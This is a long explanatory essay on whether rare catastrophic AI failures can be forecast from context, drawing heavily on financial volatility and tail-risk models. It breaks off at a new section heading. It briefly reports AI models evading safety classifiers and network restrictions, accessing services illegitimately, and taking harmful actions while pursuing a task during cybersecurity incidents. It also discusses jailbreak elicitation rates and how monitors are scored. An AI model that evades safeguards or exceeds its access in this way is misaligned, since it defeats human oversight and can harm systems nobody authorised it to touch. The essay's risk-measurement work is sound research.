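# Can rare catastrophic AI failures be predicted from their context?

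## What it means to predict a rare failure from its context

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, writes text one piece at a time. It picks each piece at random, using probabilities that depend on everything written so far, so the same request can produce different responses. Companies also connect these models to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and let them act as agents that carry out tasks over many steps. Most uses go as intended, but a few go badly wrong, as when a chatbot gives out working instructions for a poison gas or an agent breaks into a computer system that nobody authorised it to touch. Knowing the context, meaning the prompt, the task, the tools and the state of the run before things went wrong, may make the worst of these failures easier to predict, even though they are so rare that they seem impossible to forecast. Researchers disagree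 about how much it helps.

### Why testing misses rare failures

Developers test a model on far fewer queries than its users will send. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical test sets at hundreds to thousands of queries and daily use at billions. In mid-2025, people sent ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to the United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. It had more than 700 million weekly users then, and 1.2 billion by November 2026, according to OpenAI's head of consumer products, as reported in Sina's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). At the 2025 volume, a failure that occurs once in ten million messages would occur about 250 times a day, but a test of 3,000 messages would have a 99.97% chance of missing it.

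If none of n patients in a drug trial suffers a given side effect, the true risk could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. If the true risk is p, the chance that none of the n patients has the side effect is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. By this rule of thumb, a language model that passes 3,000 tests without a failure could still have a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, and it would take 30 million such tests to lower the limit to 1 in ten million. The rule also assumes that the test queries resemble the ones users will send, and that the tester recognises failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* cautions that detecting no events does not show that a treatment is harmless, and advises reviewers to ask how thorough the search was.

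Safety training makes a model better behaved but also harder to test. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) points out that many freshly trained models frequently produce undesirable outputs, and that later training and guardrails make those outputs improbable without removing them. Once the probability is small enough, a plain sample of the model's outputs will almost certainly give an estimate of zero. The paper's lay summary compares developers to people who plan for tsunamis, since an outcome that is hard to see is also hard to protect against. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) calls direct sampling highly inefficient for estimating the probability of such failures. *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, Anthropic's plain-language account of work by Jones and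 colleagues, gives the example of a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards, that might fail on thousands of attempts in testing and then work after a million attempts by real users.

### Rates with and without context

It helps to define failure in advance as a specific unacceptable outcome, so that each use of the model either ends in it or does not. The *unconditional rate* is the share of all uses that end in failure, whatever the context. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 5 had occasionally tried to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions, and more rarely to access a service illegitimately. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the completions (single responses from the model) that the company monitored during internal use. In September Anthropic gave the same ceiling for similar misconduct by a newer model,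 Mythos 5.1. None of this was catastrophic, but it illustrates a limit of unconditional rates, because readers cannot tell from these figures whether the misconduct is spread across all kinds of task or concentrated in a few.

Predicting a rare failure from its context requires the *failure probability given context*, which is the chance of failure in one particular context over repeated runs. Jones and colleagues measure it for single prompts and call it the elicitation probability. They sample many outputs from the same prompt and count the fraction that show the behaviour. Many prompts had a probability below 1 in 100 but above zero, including jailbreak prompts that the model refused on most attempts. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that a prompt is safe.

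The unconditional rate is a weighted average of these probabilities:

unconditional rate = sum over all contexts of (share of uses in the context) × (failure probability given the context)

The average failure rate doesn't show whether the risk is spread evenly across prompts or concentrated in a few. A million prompts that each fail once in 100,000 attempts have the same average rate as a million prompts of which ten always fail and the rest never do. Context helps predict failure only in the second case, where knowing the prompt is enough to tell whether it will fail.

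The *tail* of a distribution is the part that holds its rare, extreme outcomes. In finance, the distribution is usually of gains and losses, and crashes are in the tail. With AI, the word has two uses, because we can rank outcomes by how much harm they do or contexts by how likely they are to fail. Jones and colleagues rank contexts, so their tail consists of the few prompts most likely to produce the behaviour. The two tails can differ, since a prompt that produces a mild insult every time has an extremely high probability of failure but does trivial harm.

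### A worked example

Suppose people use a model 100 million times. One use in a thousand occurs in a risky context, such as when an agent with broad permissions has just run into an obstacle. One in 100 of these risky uses fails, compared with one in 10 million of all other uses. These numbers are invented but not unrealistic for a system used this often.

| | Uses | Failure probability | Expected failures |
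| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risky contexts | 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 1,000 |
| All other contexts | 99,900,000 | 1 in 10 million | about 10 |
| All uses | 100,000,000 | about 1 in 100,000 | about 1,010 |

Sorting the uses by context shows that about 99% of the failures fall in 0.1% of the uses, and that a use in a risky context is 100,000 times as likely to fail as a use in any other context. Someone who had only the bottom row would miss this pattern and call the failure a freak event. Sorting also makes failures easier to find in testing. A thousand uses from the risky contexts would contain about ten failures, while a random thousand would have a 99% chance of containing none.

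Even in the risky contexts, though, 99 uses in 100 go well. Someone who knows exactly which contexts are risky should still be very confident that any given use in them will go well, and may have no idea which use will fail.

The example simplifies in at least two ways that favor prediction. It assumes an observer can sort the uses without error, but a real *monitor* (a rule or model that flags uses as risky based on their context) would miss some dangerous uses and flag many harmless ones. It also treats every failure as equally bad. If each of the ten failures in ordinary contexts did a hundred times as much damage as a failure in a risky context, ordinary contexts would account for half of the harm.

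In another way the example may be too pessimistic. How risky a context is depends on how finely one describes it. A more detailed description of the 100,000 risky uses might show that 10,000 of them each have a one-in-ten chance of failing and the rest never fail. Only data can show how far uses can be separated this way. Even the most detailed description probably can't separate every failure from every success, because a model that samples its words at random can respond well and badly to exactly the same prompt.

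### How researchers score a monitor

The usual metric is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the chance that a monitor gives a random failure a higher score than a random success, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. In the worked example, a monitor that gives all the risky uses one score and all other uses a lower one has an AUROC of about 0.995, even though it cannot distinguish between any two risky uses.

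Esfandiaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, found the same thing on a small scale in real software tasks. An agent tried each of two programming problems ten times. It solved the easy one nine times and the hard one once. A predictor that ignores the individual runs and gives every attempt its task's failure rate, 0.1 for the easy task and 0.9 for the hard one, has an AUROC of 0.900 over the twenty runs but exactly 0.500 within either task.

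We can check this by counting pairs. Ten failures and ten successes make 100 pairs. In 81 of them, the failure comes from the hard task and the success from the easy one, so the predictor ranks them correctly. In 18, both runs come from the same task and tie. The remaining pair is ranked backwards. Counting each tie as half gives 90 out of 100, all of it from distinguishing the harder task from the easier one. These were ordinary failures to fix a bug, far more common than catastrophes, but the arithmetic does not depend on how bad the failure is.

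### Four things people call prediction

Seismologists' distinctions between predictions, forecasts and probabilities are useful here. The US Geological Survey's page *What is the difference between earthquake early warning, earthquake forecasts, earthquake probabilities* reserves "prediction" for a statement of a quake's time, place and magnitude, which nobody can yet make. Long-run probabilities and aftershock forecasts are possible. The survey also estimates that about 5% of earthquakes are followed by a larger one nearby within a week. That estimate is useful even though a larger quake usually doesn't follow.

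The least demanding way to predict AI failures is to forecast their overall rate. In the worked example, the forecast would be about 1,010 failures in the next 100 million uses, with no claim about where they will occur. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method for making such forecasts. The company takes recent conversations with an older model, removes that model's response, has the new model write its own and counts how often the result is unacceptable. The contexts are real, but the method only produces a rate. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, and a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of a million. The overall rate in the worked example is just high enough for the method to measure, but the rate in ordinary contexts is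 far too low.

Ranking contexts by risk is a different task, and the predictor based only on which programming problem was harder did it well. A developer can act on such a ranking without knowing how any single run will end, for example by running more tests in the riskiest contexts, withholding certain tools there or requiring human oversight.

To warn about one run before it fails, an observer also needs something in the run itself that separates the 1,000 risky uses that will fail from the 99,000 that began in the same kind of context and will not. Here, an *early warning* means an alarm before the failure begins, not detection once it is under way. The Geological Survey instead uses the phrase for alerts sent after an earthquake has started, seconds before the shaking arrives.

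Finally, people sometimes treat an explanation of a past failure as if it were a prediction. When Anthropic investigated a series of cybersecurity incidents involving Claude, it identified two recurring problems. Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was operating on the real internet, and it was willing to take harmful actions in narrow pursuit of a task. Both may be good explanations, but to forecast from them, someone would also have to count how often Claude reasoned the same way and did no harm, which can't be done by studying the incidents alone.

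### What an observer can know in time

A context is useful for prevention only if someone can observe it before the failure. The prompt, the task and the agent's permissions are available before a run starts. The steps so far and the error messages become available during the run. So does the model's internal state (the numbers inside the network as it works), but only to someone with access to the model itself. The run's total length and final result are known only when it ends, which is too late.

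The distinction is easy to get wrong in an experiment because the researcher has the whole record. Suppose a study reports how well a monitor does "a fifth of the way through" each run. Finding that point requires knowing the run's total length, which nobody knows while the agent is still working. Length can also reveal the outcome. Esfandiaridoulabi and colleagues cite an analysis of 9,374 coding-agent runs in which, for any one agent, failed runs were longer than successful ones. They therefore place their checkpoints after a fixed number of turns, which an observer can count as they happen.

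Some of the facts that an investigation finds were visible all along. The evidence that Claude was on the real internet existed during the runs that Anthropic examined, so a monitor could in principle have detected it. It is harder to say whether anyone would have known beforehand to look for it.

### The competing views

Some hold that AI failures cluster in recognisable contexts, much as they do in the worked example, so someone who knows the signs can anticipate most of the danger. A parallel claim in finance is that crashes look ordinary once one allows for current volatility, the typical size of price moves over a period. Others hold that very large and very rare outcomes remain possible however much one knows about the context. Both could be true of the same system, as in the example, where 1,000 failures cluster and ten do not. Jones and colleagues instead forecast the tail without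 identifying the contexts, by extrapolating from the riskiest prompts in a small sample to the riskiest in a much larger one. A prediction can also cause harm if people see a low reading and drop precautions they still need. Jones and colleagues acknowledge this about forecasts like their own, since one that comes out too low gives developers "a false sense of security".

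## The case from finance that crashes are foreseeable in context

Stock markets are a good place to test whether context makes rare disasters foreseeable, because exchanges have recorded daily prices for many decades. On most days a large stock index moves by about 1% or less, but occasionally it loses 5% or 10%. In a list of daily moves, the largest look far out of line with the rest. The economists Robert Engle and Tim Bollerslev, and researchers who built on their work, argue that many of these losses look much less strange given how turbulent the market already was.

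### Volatility clustering

In *Risk and Volatility* (2004), the published version of his Nobel lecture, Engle lists three features that returns (percentage changes in price) share across nearly all risky assets. Returns are almost unpredictable, they include surprisingly many extreme values, and both the extremes and the quiet periods cluster in time. Days with large moves therefore tend to come soon after other days with large moves. Because this clustering is in the size of moves and not their direction, a forecaster can have a good idea of how far the market might move tomorrow without knowing whether it will rise or fall.

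Engle attributes the pattern to how news reaches investors. Prices change when people learn something about an asset's future payments, and this news comes in bunches. Wars, elections and central bank meetings produce weeks or months of it. A single announcement can also cause days of trading while investors watch each other to work out what the news is worth. Over years, the state of the economy matters too, because the same news moves prices more in a recession than in a boom.

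### The GARCH model

Before Engle's work, traders usually estimated volatility as the standard deviation of returns over some recent period. A long period gave a figure that was out of date, while a short one gave a figure full of noise. In 1979 Engle devised a model that takes a weighted average of past squared forecast errors and estimates the best weights from the data. He wanted it for a question about inflation and business cycles, and it found no link between them, but finance turned out to have the frequent data that the method needs. Bollerslev generalised it in 1986, and the simplest version of his model, GARCH(1,1), became the standard one:

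tomorrow's variance = ω + α × (today's move squared) + β × today's variance

Variance is volatility squared, and "today's variance" is the model's forecast for today. Researchers estimate ω, α and β from past returns. Engle reads the formula as a weighted average of three forecasts: the long-run average variance, the previous forecast, and a very crude forecast based on today's move alone.

Realistic values for daily stock returns are α = 0.09 and β = 0.90, which leave a weight of 0.01 for the long-run average variance. If long-run volatility is 1% a day and we measure moves in percent, ω is also 0.01. Suppose the forecast for today was 1% and the market falls by 5%. Tomorrow's forecast variance is 0.01 + 0.09 × 25 + 0.90 × 1 = 3.16, which is a volatility of about 1.8%. Another 5% move tomorrow, up or down, would raise the next forecast to about 2.3%. If markets then calm down, the expected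 gap between the variance and its long-run average shrinks by only 1% a day, so it takes about 69 trading days, or more than three months, to halve.

The formula does not include the causes of market turbulence. Engle treats past moves as observable signs that help with forecasting, and advises against reading them as causes. If modellers could include the true causes, he writes, they would not need the past moves. Later versions of the model add other signs. Several give falls more weight than rises, because a large fall tends to be followed by more volatility than an equally large rise.

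### How normal shocks produce a fat tail

In the model, each day's return is that day's volatility multiplied by a random shock, plus a small average return that can be ignored here. Suppose the shocks follow a normal distribution, a bell curve in which extreme values are vanishingly rare. For someone who knows a day's volatility, that day's return also follows a bell curve. But someone who pools the returns from all days gets a mix of narrow bell curves from calm days and wide ones from turbulent days. Returns from calm days cluster near zero and turbulent days supply the extremes, so the pooled distribution has a much fatter tail than any single day's.

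Kurtosis measures how heavy the tails are, and equals 3 for a normal distribution. For GARCH(1,1) with normal shocks it is

kurtosis = 3 × (1 − (α + β)²) / (1 − (α + β)² − 2α²)

With α = 0.09 and β = 0.90, this comes to 3 × 0.0199 / 0.0037, or about 16. The figure is very sensitive to the inputs. If α were 0.10 and β were 0.89, the kurtosis would be infinite, and a few years of data could easily be too little to distinguish the two cases.

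Far out, the pooled tail follows a power law, as Cotter (2011), in *Varying the VaR for Unconditional and Conditional Environments*, notes is true of such models even when the shocks themselves are thin-tailed. The chance of a move larger than x is then roughly proportional to x^(−κ), where the exponent κ is the positive solution of

E[(αZ² + β)^(κ/2)] = 1

Here Z is a standard normal shock and E means the average over its possible values. Ignoring the small constant ω, αZ² + β is the factor by which the variance changes each day. This factor averages 0.99, so turbulence usually dies away. But a run of large shocks can multiply the variance several times over, and such runs produce the power law.

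Setting κ to 4 makes the left side 3α² + 2αβ + β², which is 0.9963. This is just below 1, so the true exponent is a little above 4. Solving numerically gives about 4.4, which makes a move twice as large about 21 times as rare. If volatility were constant and shocks were normal, a fall of 8 standard deviations would instead be about 50 billion times as rare as one of 4.

The main argument for context is that fat tails in the pooled data can arise simply from a bell curve whose width changes, so they do not prove that any single day was impossible to forecast.

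The probability of a crash depends heavily on current volatility. If daily shocks are normally distributed and volatility is 1% a day, an 8% fall is an 8-standard-deviation event with a probability of about 6 × 10^(−16), or once in more than six trillion years. When volatility is 4%, the same fall is a 2-standard-deviation event with a probability of about 2.3%, or one trading day in 44. An analyst who used the long-run average every day would call the fall impossible, while one who had watched volatility climb to 4% would expect such a fall about every two months for as long as volatility stayed there.

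### What remains once volatility is known

The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that shocks are normally distributed, which is least certain for extreme shocks, where it matters most. McNeil and Frey (1999), in *Estimation of Tail-Related Risk Measures for Heteroscedastic Financial Time Series*, dropped this assumption and estimated the tail of the shock distribution from data. They wanted to set what banks call *value at risk*, a limit that the next day's loss should exceed only rarely, say on one day in a hundred.

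Their method has two steps. They first fit a GARCH model to the last 1,000 daily returns, which gives a volatility forecast for each of those days and for the next one. They subtract each day's forecast average return from the actual return and divide the difference by that day's forecast volatility. The result, called a residual, estimates the day's shock. A 4% loss on a day with a 2% volatility forecast and a 2% loss on a day with a 1% volatility forecast both become losses of about 2.

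They then apply extreme value theory, the mathematics of how the largest values in a sample behave, to the largest 10% of these residuals. For a very wide class of distributions, the amounts by which observations exceed a high threshold approach a single family of curves, called the generalised Pareto distribution. If a residual exceeds the threshold, the chance that it does so by more than y is

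(1 + ξy/s)^(−1/ξ)

where s sets the scale and ξ the shape. A positive ξ means a power-law tail with exponent 1/ξ, and a ξ of zero means a thinner, exponential one. The loss limit for tomorrow is the forecast average plus the forecast volatility times the chosen extreme value of the residuals. The volatility changes daily, so the limit widens in turbulent markets and narrows in calm ones.

The order of the steps matters because the standard theory assumes that observations are independent. Raw returns cluster, so they clearly aren't independent. McNeil and Frey divided returns by volatility and found that the residuals looked close to independent.

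The residuals did not look normal, however. In their main example, 1,000 days of the Standard & Poor's index that include the crash of October 1987, McNeil and Frey estimated ξ at 0.224 for losses. That is a power law with an exponent of about 4.5, in a conditional tail, meaning the extreme outcomes that remain possible after one has allowed for current volatility. For gains they found no fat tail at all. Putting their estimates for losses into the formula changes the odds of an 8% fall a great deal:

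| Volatility forecast | Size of an 8% fall | Chance with normal shocks | Chance with the fitted tail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 8 standard deviations | 1 in 1.6 quadrillion | about 1 in 3,300 |
| 4% | 2 standard deviations | 1 in 44 | about 1 in 33 |

If shocks are normally distributed, a rise in volatility from 1% to 4% makes an 8% fall tens of trillions of times as likely. With the fitted tail, it makes the fall about 100 times as likely. Context is still very informative, but low volatility no longer makes a market safe. If a market spent one day in a hundred at 4% volatility and the rest at 1%, about half of its 8% falls would happen on low-volatility days.

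The figure of 1 in 3,300 is very rough. We can't determine how often such crashes happen from a single sample of 1,000 days, chosen to include one of the worst on record. The standard error of ξ is 0.122, and changing ξ by one standard error in either direction, with the scale held fixed, gives a range from about 1 in 1,100 to 1 in 25,000. Nassim Taleb, a former options trader and the best-known critic of such models, considers this sort of uncertainty enough reason to reject them.

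### How the method did on past data

McNeil and Frey backtested their method by running it on past data as though each day's outcome were still unknown. They used the Standard & Poor's index from 1960 to 1993, the German DAX index and BMW's share price from 1973 to 1996, the exchange rate between the dollar and the pound from 1980 to 1996, and the price of gold from 1980 to 1997. Each day they refitted the model to the previous 1,000 days, set limits for the next day and checked whether the loss exceeded them. If a 99% limit is right, losses should exceed it on 1% of days. Developers can backtest a monitor for AI failures in much the same way.

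Over the five series together there were 24,393 test days, with these results:

| Method | Losses beyond the 99% limit | Losses beyond the 99.5% limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number expected | 244 | 122 |
| McNeil and Frey's two steps | 236 | 135 |
| GARCH with normal shocks | 363 | 238 |
| Extreme value theory without volatility | 260 | 149 |

Limits based on normal shocks tracked volatility, but losses passed the 99.5% limit almost twice as often as they should have. McNeil and Frey tested each method 15 times, once on each series at each of three levels (95%, 99% and 99.5%). The limits based on normal shocks failed 11 of these tests, while McNeil and Frey's own limits failed none.

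Extreme value theory applied directly to raw returns did almost as well on the total number of losses that exceeded its limits, and failed only three tests. But its limits could barely respond to changes in volatility, so losses tended to exceed them several times in a row in periods of stress. A bank using these limits would have had about the right number of such losses over twenty years, but many of them would have come in the same few weeks. The statistical test does not penalize this clustering because it counts only the total.

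The two-step method gave good estimates of how often large losses would occur, but it was less accurate at predicting the average size of losses that passed the limit, called the *expected shortfall*. For catastrophes, this average may matter more than the number of times a limit fails. Assuming normal shocks gave estimates that were too low in every case. McNeil and Frey's own estimates were significantly too low in 4 of the 15 cases, including two stock indices, the Standard & Poor's at both of the higher levels and the DAX at the highest.

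Later research mostly supports the approach. *Predicting tail-related risk measures* (2008) examined data that do not follow a GARCH process and found that the two steps still generally forecast very well. In *GARCH-UGH*, Kaibuchi, Kawasaki and Stupfler (2021) cite one study that found the results sensitive to the choice of volatility model and two that found no difference. They also correct a bias in the second step, and the correction made next-day limits more accurate for three stock indices and an exchange rate.

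Knowing current volatility helps less as the forecast horizon grows. Danielsson and de Vries, in *Value at Risk and Extreme Returns*, argue that monthly returns show almost no volatility clustering but still have fat tails, so a pension fund manager with a long horizon should use the unconditional distribution. McNeil and Frey dispute their preference for unconditional methods in daily risk measurement, and the backtests support McNeil and Frey. The two positions are compatible if context is informative for days or weeks and then becomes less informative.

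### The test of 2008

The 2008 financial crisis was a harder test, since volatility rose to near-record levels within weeks. In *A practical guide to volatility forecasting through calm and storm*, Brownlees, Engle and Kelly asked whether the models had failed. They compared five GARCH-family models on 27 stock indices and ten exchange rates, using data from 1990 onwards. They made forecasts for 2001 to 2008, from one day to one month ahead, and looked separately at September to December 2008.

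Nobody can observe volatility directly, even afterwards, so the researchers compared each forecast with estimates of it. One was the day's squared return. For the S&P 500 they also used *realised variance*, a much more precise estimate that adds up squared price moves over short intervals within the day. Their main scoring measure does not depend on the level of volatility, so a forecast that is 20% too low gets the same penalty in a calm market as in a turbulent one.

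According to the study's *Online Appendix*, one-day forecast errors for the S&P 500 were only modestly larger in late 2008 than over the whole period, and errors across the wider set of assets were virtually unchanged. One-month forecast errors for the S&P 500 were twice as large as usual when measured against squared returns and four times as large when measured against realised variance. Brownlees and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the surge in volatility should have been within risk managers' 1% confidence intervals up to a month ahead.

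This shows that the crisis was not a one-in-a-trillion event for someone who followed the models, but they still may not have expected it, because an outcome can lie inside a 99% interval and be very unlikely. Success at forecasting one day ahead was also easier to achieve than it may sound, because by October 2008 markets had been falling violently for weeks and each evening's forecast already included that day's move. A one-day forecast would have been useful to a trader who could sell the next morning, but much less useful to a bank that needed months to raise capital.

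The appendix also reports that returns over short horizons did not appear to violate the assumption of normal shocks, although longer horizons brought substantially more extreme outcomes than a normal distribution implies. The short-horizon result is in tension with McNeil and Frey, who found fat tails in daily residuals from earlier decades. Their much longer record is better evidence, because a few months of daily data contain too few extreme days to reveal much about events expected once in several years.

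*An International Comparison of Implied, Realized and GARCH Volatility Forecasts*, by Kourtis, Markellos and Symeonidis, however, found that all five kinds of forecast it tested did significantly worse during the crisis, between August 2008 and December 2009. The study covered 13 stock indices in ten countries from 2000 to 2012. The forecasts included a GARCH model that gives extra weight to falls, a model built on realised volatility over the past day, week and month, and forecasts drawn from the prices of options, which reflect how much volatility traders expect. Over the whole period, the GARCH forecasts explained on average about 67% of the variation in the next day's volatility and about 56% of the variation over the next month. But for the S&P 500, the GARCH model's typical one-day error tripled, from about 0.25 percentage points before the crisis to 0.74 during it. The model built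 on realised volatility was the most accurate at one day, and its error still grew to 2.7 times its earlier size.

Much of the conflict between the two studies may come from how they measure error. If volatility is 1% and the forecast is 1.2%, the error is 0.2 points. If volatility is 4% and the forecast is 4.8%, the error is 0.8 points, although both forecasts are 20% too high. The tripling of error is in percentage points, so it would occur if volatility tripled and the forecasts stayed just as accurate in proportion. The second error measure that Kourtis and colleagues use also rises with volatility. But they report similar conclusions when they forecast the logarithm of volatility, which treats errors in proportion, so higher volatility probably doesn't explain all of the deterioration. Their crisis period is also a year longer than the other study's.

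Judging by both studies, one-day forecasts from volatility models remained informative through the crisis. Forecasts a month ahead, which would have given a more useful warning, were much worse than usual, even by the measure that favours the models.

### The size of a move and not its date

These models forecast how wide the range of likely moves is. Their forecasts rank days well by risk, but they don't predict which day the market will crash, or even whether it will rise or fall. At 4% volatility with normal shocks, 43 days in 44 pass without an 8% fall, and an 8% rise is just as likely as the fall. Similarly, in the risky contexts in the earlier example of AI failures, 99 uses in 100 went well.

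A volatility model also gives a high reading only after some turbulence. In the GARCH example, the 5% fall that raised the forecast to 1.8% came on a day when the forecast was 1%. The model gave no sign of that fall, but it indicated the danger on the following days fairly well. That is often enough to act on when a crash builds up over weeks, as in 2008. The model gives no warning of a sudden crash in a quiet market, though with a fat-tailed distribution it does account for the fact that such crashes happen.

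Banks and investors can still act on a risk forecast that changes with volatility. A reviewer objected to McNeil and Frey that limits based on such a forecast would make a bank's required capital swing wildly. They replied that a bank that cannot change its capital quickly may well be able to reduce its positions. Cotter points out that constant adjustment is expensive, because each change in the forecast adds trading costs. He recommends that investors use both the conditional measure, to judge the present danger, and the unconditional one, to judge how large a loss they must be able to survive over many years.

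### Dragon-kings

Didier Sornette, a physicist who spent much of his career at ETH Zurich, makes the separate and bolder claim that the very largest crashes have their own mechanism, which leaves traces beforehand. In *Stock market crashes are outliers* (1998), Anders Johansen and Sornette measured drawdowns in the Dow Jones index, meaning the total loss over each unbroken run of falling prices. An exponential curve fitted nearly all of them, but the three largest, in 1914, 1929 and 1987, were far larger than the curve predicted. Sornette later named such events *dragon-kings*, because they stand apart from the rest of the distribution as a king's wealth does from that of his subjects.

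The proposed mechanism is imitation. Investors buy because others are buying, which pushes the price up and attracts more buyers, until the price is growing faster than exponentially. Growth of that kind cannot last, and as it proceeds the market becomes so unstable that a minor disturbance can bring it down. Sornette and his colleagues look for two signs of this, an accelerating price and oscillations around the trend that become quicker and quicker. They fit the formula

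expected log price = A + B(T − t)^m + C(T − t)^m cos(k ln(T − t) − φ)

in which t is the present date and T is the time at which the bubble is most likely to end. The theory allows a bubble to end without a crash, so even a correct value of T gives only a period of high danger. If the theory is right, though, it covers just the case in which volatility models are silent, since prices can accelerate upwards while daily moves remain small.

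Its forecasting record is mixed. In July 2009, Sornette's group announced that Chinese share prices were in a bubble that would probably end between 17 and 27 July. The Shanghai index peaked on 4 August and lost more than a fifth of its value by the end of the month. In 2002, however, Sornette and Wei-Xing Zhou used a related formula for falling markets to predict that American shares would rise until about the start of 2003 and then drop severely until the first half of 2004. The S&P 500 instead gained about 26% in 2003.

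The formula has seven adjustable quantities, so it can fit many price rises in hindsight, including some that don't end in a crash. Judging it requires a record of every alarm the group has raised and every crash that came without one. The group took a step towards this in November 2009, when it began encrypting its forecasts and revealing them months later, so that nobody could leave out the failures. But large bubbles are rare, and a handful of dated forecasts is much weaker evidence than the 24,393 daily tests behind McNeil and Frey's more modest claim.

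## The case from finance that extreme losses stay unforeseeable

Most critics of volatility models accept that turbulent days cluster, but doubt that this clustering can yield trustworthy odds for the largest losses. Some argue that a few extreme days dominate the data so heavily that nobody can estimate the quantities the models depend on. Others argue that markets change too much for past odds to hold, and at least one critic denies that crashes have odds at all.

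### Taleb's objection to variance

GARCH forecasts variance, which is an average of squared returns. The precision of an estimate of that average depends on the *fourth moment*, the average of returns raised to the fourth power. If returns have a power-law tail with an exponent of 4 or less, the true fourth moment is infinite. Any sample still gives a finite figure, but that figure jumps with each new extreme return and never converges.

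Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, argues that financial returns are of this kind, and that GARCH is therefore invalid, along with most other methods built on variance. One of his tests measures how much of the sum of all the fourth powers comes from the single largest day. In 10,000 draws from a normal distribution, the share should be about 0.8%. He ran the test on market data up to August 2008, with results that include these:

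| Market | Years of data | Share of the fourth moment from one day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Silver | 46 | 94% |
| S&P 500 | 56 | 79% |
| Crude oil | 26 | 79% |
| Nikkei (Japan) | 23 | 72% |
| FTSE (Britain) | 25 | 54% |
| Yen | 38 | 27% |
| DAX (Germany) | 18 | 20% |

The S&P 500 figure comes from 19 October 1987, when the index fell by about 20%. Kurtosis depends on the fourth power of each move, so a 20% fall counts as much as 160,000 moves of 1%, and 56 years contain only about 14,000 trading days. Someone who measured kurtosis in 1986 would have had no hint of its value two years later. Taleb concludes that with standard methods "we would never be able to determine 'how fat' the tails were". He also cites US weekly jobless claims, where a single observation in April 2020 raised the kurtosis from 8 to more than 550.

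Taleb also looked at longer periods. Monthly returns are sums of many daily ones, so they should normally look closer to a bell curve. In the S&P 500 data, monthly kurtosis was no lower than daily. But when he shuffled the days into a random order, kurtosis fell as the period lengthened. He therefore attributes the fat tails to the clustering of volatility, which is close to Engle's view. Shuffling leaves the daily returns unchanged, so this test can show only why the tails stay fat over a month.

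A defender of GARCH can reply that the model itself produces samples like these. In *Is GARCH(1,1) as good a model...?*, Stărică (2003) estimated α at 0.0897 and β at 0.9061 for the S&P 500 between 1995 and 2003. With normal shocks, those values give an infinite fourth moment. Returns simulated from this model could therefore be dominated by a few days, even though every shock was normal and the model was exactly right. This makes Taleb's test good evidence against estimating risk from the raw fourth moment, but much weaker evidence against GARCH.

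The model needs a finite variance, and returns probably have one. Li and Peng (2026), in *Time-Varying Tails*, estimate a tail index for daily S&P 500 losses that corresponds to an exponent of about 3.3. With that exponent, the variance is finite and the fourth moment is infinite, as Taleb says. Estimates of the variance therefore improve slowly as data is added. With an exponent of 3, halving the error takes about eight times as much data, instead of the usual four.

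The usual way of fitting GARCH partly avoids this problem. In a Federal Reserve working paper, *When Tails Are Heavy*, Prono (2025) explains that the estimates behave normally if the shocks have a finite fourth moment, even if the returns do not. The S&P 500 seems to have met this condition in the past, but Prono's most recent estimates no longer support it. His alternative method did better than the usual one in most simulations with very fat tails, but its estimates still converge slowly, at a rate that depends on the unknown thickness of the tail. So Taleb overstates what GARCH requires, but even the weaker requirement may no longer be met.

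In *Errors, robustness, and the fourth quadrant* (2009), Taleb separates decisions that depend only on whether something happens from those that depend on how large it is. He worries most about the second kind when the tails are fat, and wants people to make decisions that allow for how little they can forecast. McNeil and Frey's backtests partly support him, because their method forecast how often losses would exceed a limit much better than how large those losses would be. A monitor for AI failures would likewise have an easier task estimating whether a use will fail than estimating the damage.

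### What is left after dividing by volatility

McNeil and Frey found that dividing returns by forecast volatility still leaves a fat tail. In Li and Peng's data, which run from 1990 to June 2026, excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus the normal distribution's 3) was about 11 for raw S&P 500 returns and about 2 after they divided the returns by a GARCH volatility forecast. Volatility therefore accounts for most of the excess, but the divided returns are still far from normal.

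Part of this remainder could be an artefact. In *How to apply GARCH model in risk management?*, Sun and Zhou simulated returns from a GARCH model with normal shocks, using parameters fitted to the data from McNeil and Frey's main example. When they estimated the shocks from these returns using McNeil and Frey's method, the estimates looked fat-tailed even though the true shocks were normal. They attribute this to the starting value. Estimating the shocks requires an assumed volatility for the first day, and if it is too low, the following returns are divided by too small a number.

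This probably matters less than Sun and Zhou suggest. They show only one simulated sample, and by their own formula the error in the starting variance is multiplied by β each day. If β is 0.9, less than 0.003% of the error remains after 100 days.

They also devised a test that does not use estimated shocks. It compares the tail exponent that an assumed shock distribution implies for returns with the exponent measured directly from the largest losses. They applied the test to the S&P 500 and 12 US sector indices from 1995 to 2010. It rejected normal shocks for 11 of the 13 indices, but rejected Student's t shocks, which have fatter tails, for only three, including the S&P 500. For that index, normal shocks implied an exponent of 3.92 and Student's t shocks implied 2.18, while the actual losses gave 3.05. The fat tails in the shocks therefore seem real, though for the S&P 500 they were less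 extreme than the Student's t distribution implied.

The best reply to this objection is McNeil and Frey's second step, which models the tail of the residuals separately, but it needs a lot of data. If the tail is fitted to the k largest residuals, the standard error of the shape ξ is roughly (1 + ξ)/√k. McNeil and Frey used 100 residuals from 1,000 days and got a standard error of 0.122. To reduce it to 0.03, they would have needed 16 times as much data, or about 16,000 days. That is more than 60 years of trading, and the shape of the tail would have had to stay the same throughout.

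### Parameters that drift

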